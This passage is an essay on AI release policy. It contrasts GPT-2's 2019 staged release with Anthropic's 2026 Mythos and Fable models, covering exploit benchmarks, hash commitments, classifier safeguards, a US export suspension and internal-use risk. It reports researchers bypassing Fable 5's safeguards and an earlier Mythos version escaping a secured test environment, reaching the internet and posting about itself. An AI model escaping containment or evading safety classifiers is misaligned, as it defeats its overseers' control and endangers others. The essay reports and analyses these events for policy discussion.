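None of OpenAI's scores measured harm, and Cornell's results came later. Anthropic directly measured its models' ability to attack software. In a test based on flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, according to The Decoder, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, a standard test of reproducing known flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent.

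Anthropic also named programs in which the model had found flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The programs' maintainers had fixed the examples before Anthropic described them, so they could say whether the reports were genuine.

Most of the flaws were still unrepaired, and Anthropic could not describe those without helping attackers. For many of them it published a cryptographic hash. A hash function H turns a document m into a short string of characters:

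$$h = H(m)$$

Anyone can compute the hash h from the description m, but it is practically impossible to recover m from h or to find a different document with the same hash. Anthropic published h in April and promised to publish m once a repair was available. Readers could then compute the hash of m, and a match would prove that Anthropic had written that exact description by April. A match would not prove that the flaw was serious or that the model had found it without help, but it would partly address critics' complaint in 2019 that a laboratory could make claims about a secret model that nobody could check.

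The evidence still came from Anthropic, which ran most of the tests, chose the examples, and intended to sell the product it was describing. In April, outsiders had to take the figure of "thousands" largely on trust.

### Fable 5 and the June suspension

Anthropic had said it would release models of this class to everyone once it had good enough safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

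Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's, an older model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set them to catch many harmless requests too, and they intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours trying to defeat them without finding a universal method, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. The whole model was available to the public for most purposes, with restrictions based on the subject of the request, whereas GPT-2 had been released in different sizes for different risks.

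Users were supposed to be told whenever the older model took over. But according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the company had imposed other limits covertly, and it withdrew them a day after the launch, once AI researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage".

The US government then imposed an export control, a legal restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it suspended access for everyone.

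The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the bypass had not exposed the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

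The government restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in exchange to monitor and address security threats, report malicious use to the government, and work on standards for later models. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

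Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April under a publication norm, but its successors were suspended in June by government order. The suspension was possible only because Anthropic held the weights, whereas no order could have recalled the full GPT-2 after its release in November 2019. Anthropic's control of the weights also meant that the government could cut off every customer in the world within hours, including the defenders in Glasswing, with one letter that gave no reasons. Those who warned in 2018 that central access would concentrate power were mostly thinking of companies, but governments can use that power too.

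The arrangement has since become routine. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the model is on general sale, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to models with fewer restrictions. Glasswing's members move into the Specialized Access level. This resembles the single vetting that Solaiman and colleagues suggested in 2019, but it covers only Anthropic's models, so people approved there still have to apply separately to other developers.

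### Whether people believed the warning

Critics of the GPT-2 decision had predicted that a false alarm would make people doubt later warnings. Commentators did remember the episode. The Decoder's article on Mythos said the industry had "rolled its eyes" in 2019, and repeated the claim that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

Commentators who remembered GPT-2 still took Mythos seriously. The programmer Simon Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but said he expected the caution was warranted this time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, he called the security risks credible and extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's worry in 2019 had been reasonable, although GPT-2 proved harmless. He contrasted that general precaution with the specific danger of giving attackers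 ways into almost all software. He also called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 to be withheld from the public entirely at first, but VALL-E 2 was also withheld, and anyone could download the smallest version of GPT-2 from the first day.

Some security experts had independent reasons to believe Anthropic. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, as saying that the AI-written flaw reports his team received had been obvious rubbish until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both were describing AI tools in general, not Mythos Preview, but they had seen the trend in their own work before Anthropic asked anyone to take its word. In 2019 nobody outside OpenAI had comparable experience of machine-written propaganda.

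The American government seems to have believed Anthropic's warnings about Fable 5 more readily than its assurances about the safeguards, since it shut the model down over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. That reading is uncertain because the main account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

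These reactions came from specialists who could weigh the evidence, and the public may have reacted differently. It would take an experiment to show that the GPT-2 release made people less likely to believe later warnings. For example, researchers could remind a random half of the participants about the 2019 release, have everyone read the Mythos warning, and then ask how much they believe it. GPT-2 gave people a reason to ask for proof, and Anthropic had some in 2026. The reactions on record suggest that the effect of GPT-2 was smaller than critics feared.

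### Models that stay inside the company

All these arrangements, from staged release to Glasswing, govern what a developer gives to other people. They assume that a model does little harm while the developer keeps it in-house. That was true of GPT-2, which produced text when prompted, but a model of 2026 can act on computer systems by itself.

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began to treat internal use as a risk. Before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement, it held a 24-hour review for the first time, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Keeping the weights private did not prevent an incident during internal use, when an earlier version got out of a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details on public websites about what it had done, according to The Decoder's summary of the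 system card.

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, that these were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve such models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

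The sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues. But some of the harm is public, and Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

If developers respond by releasing less, outsiders will also know less, because they usually learn about a model from the system card published with its release. Anthropic chose to publish a card for Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so for a model it did not put on general sale. A company could also use an unreleased model for its own research and sell only the results, much as OpenAI had suggested in 2025. That would keep the model from abusers, but it would give the company abilities that nobody else could examine.

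OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security, before there was a model to release or withhold.
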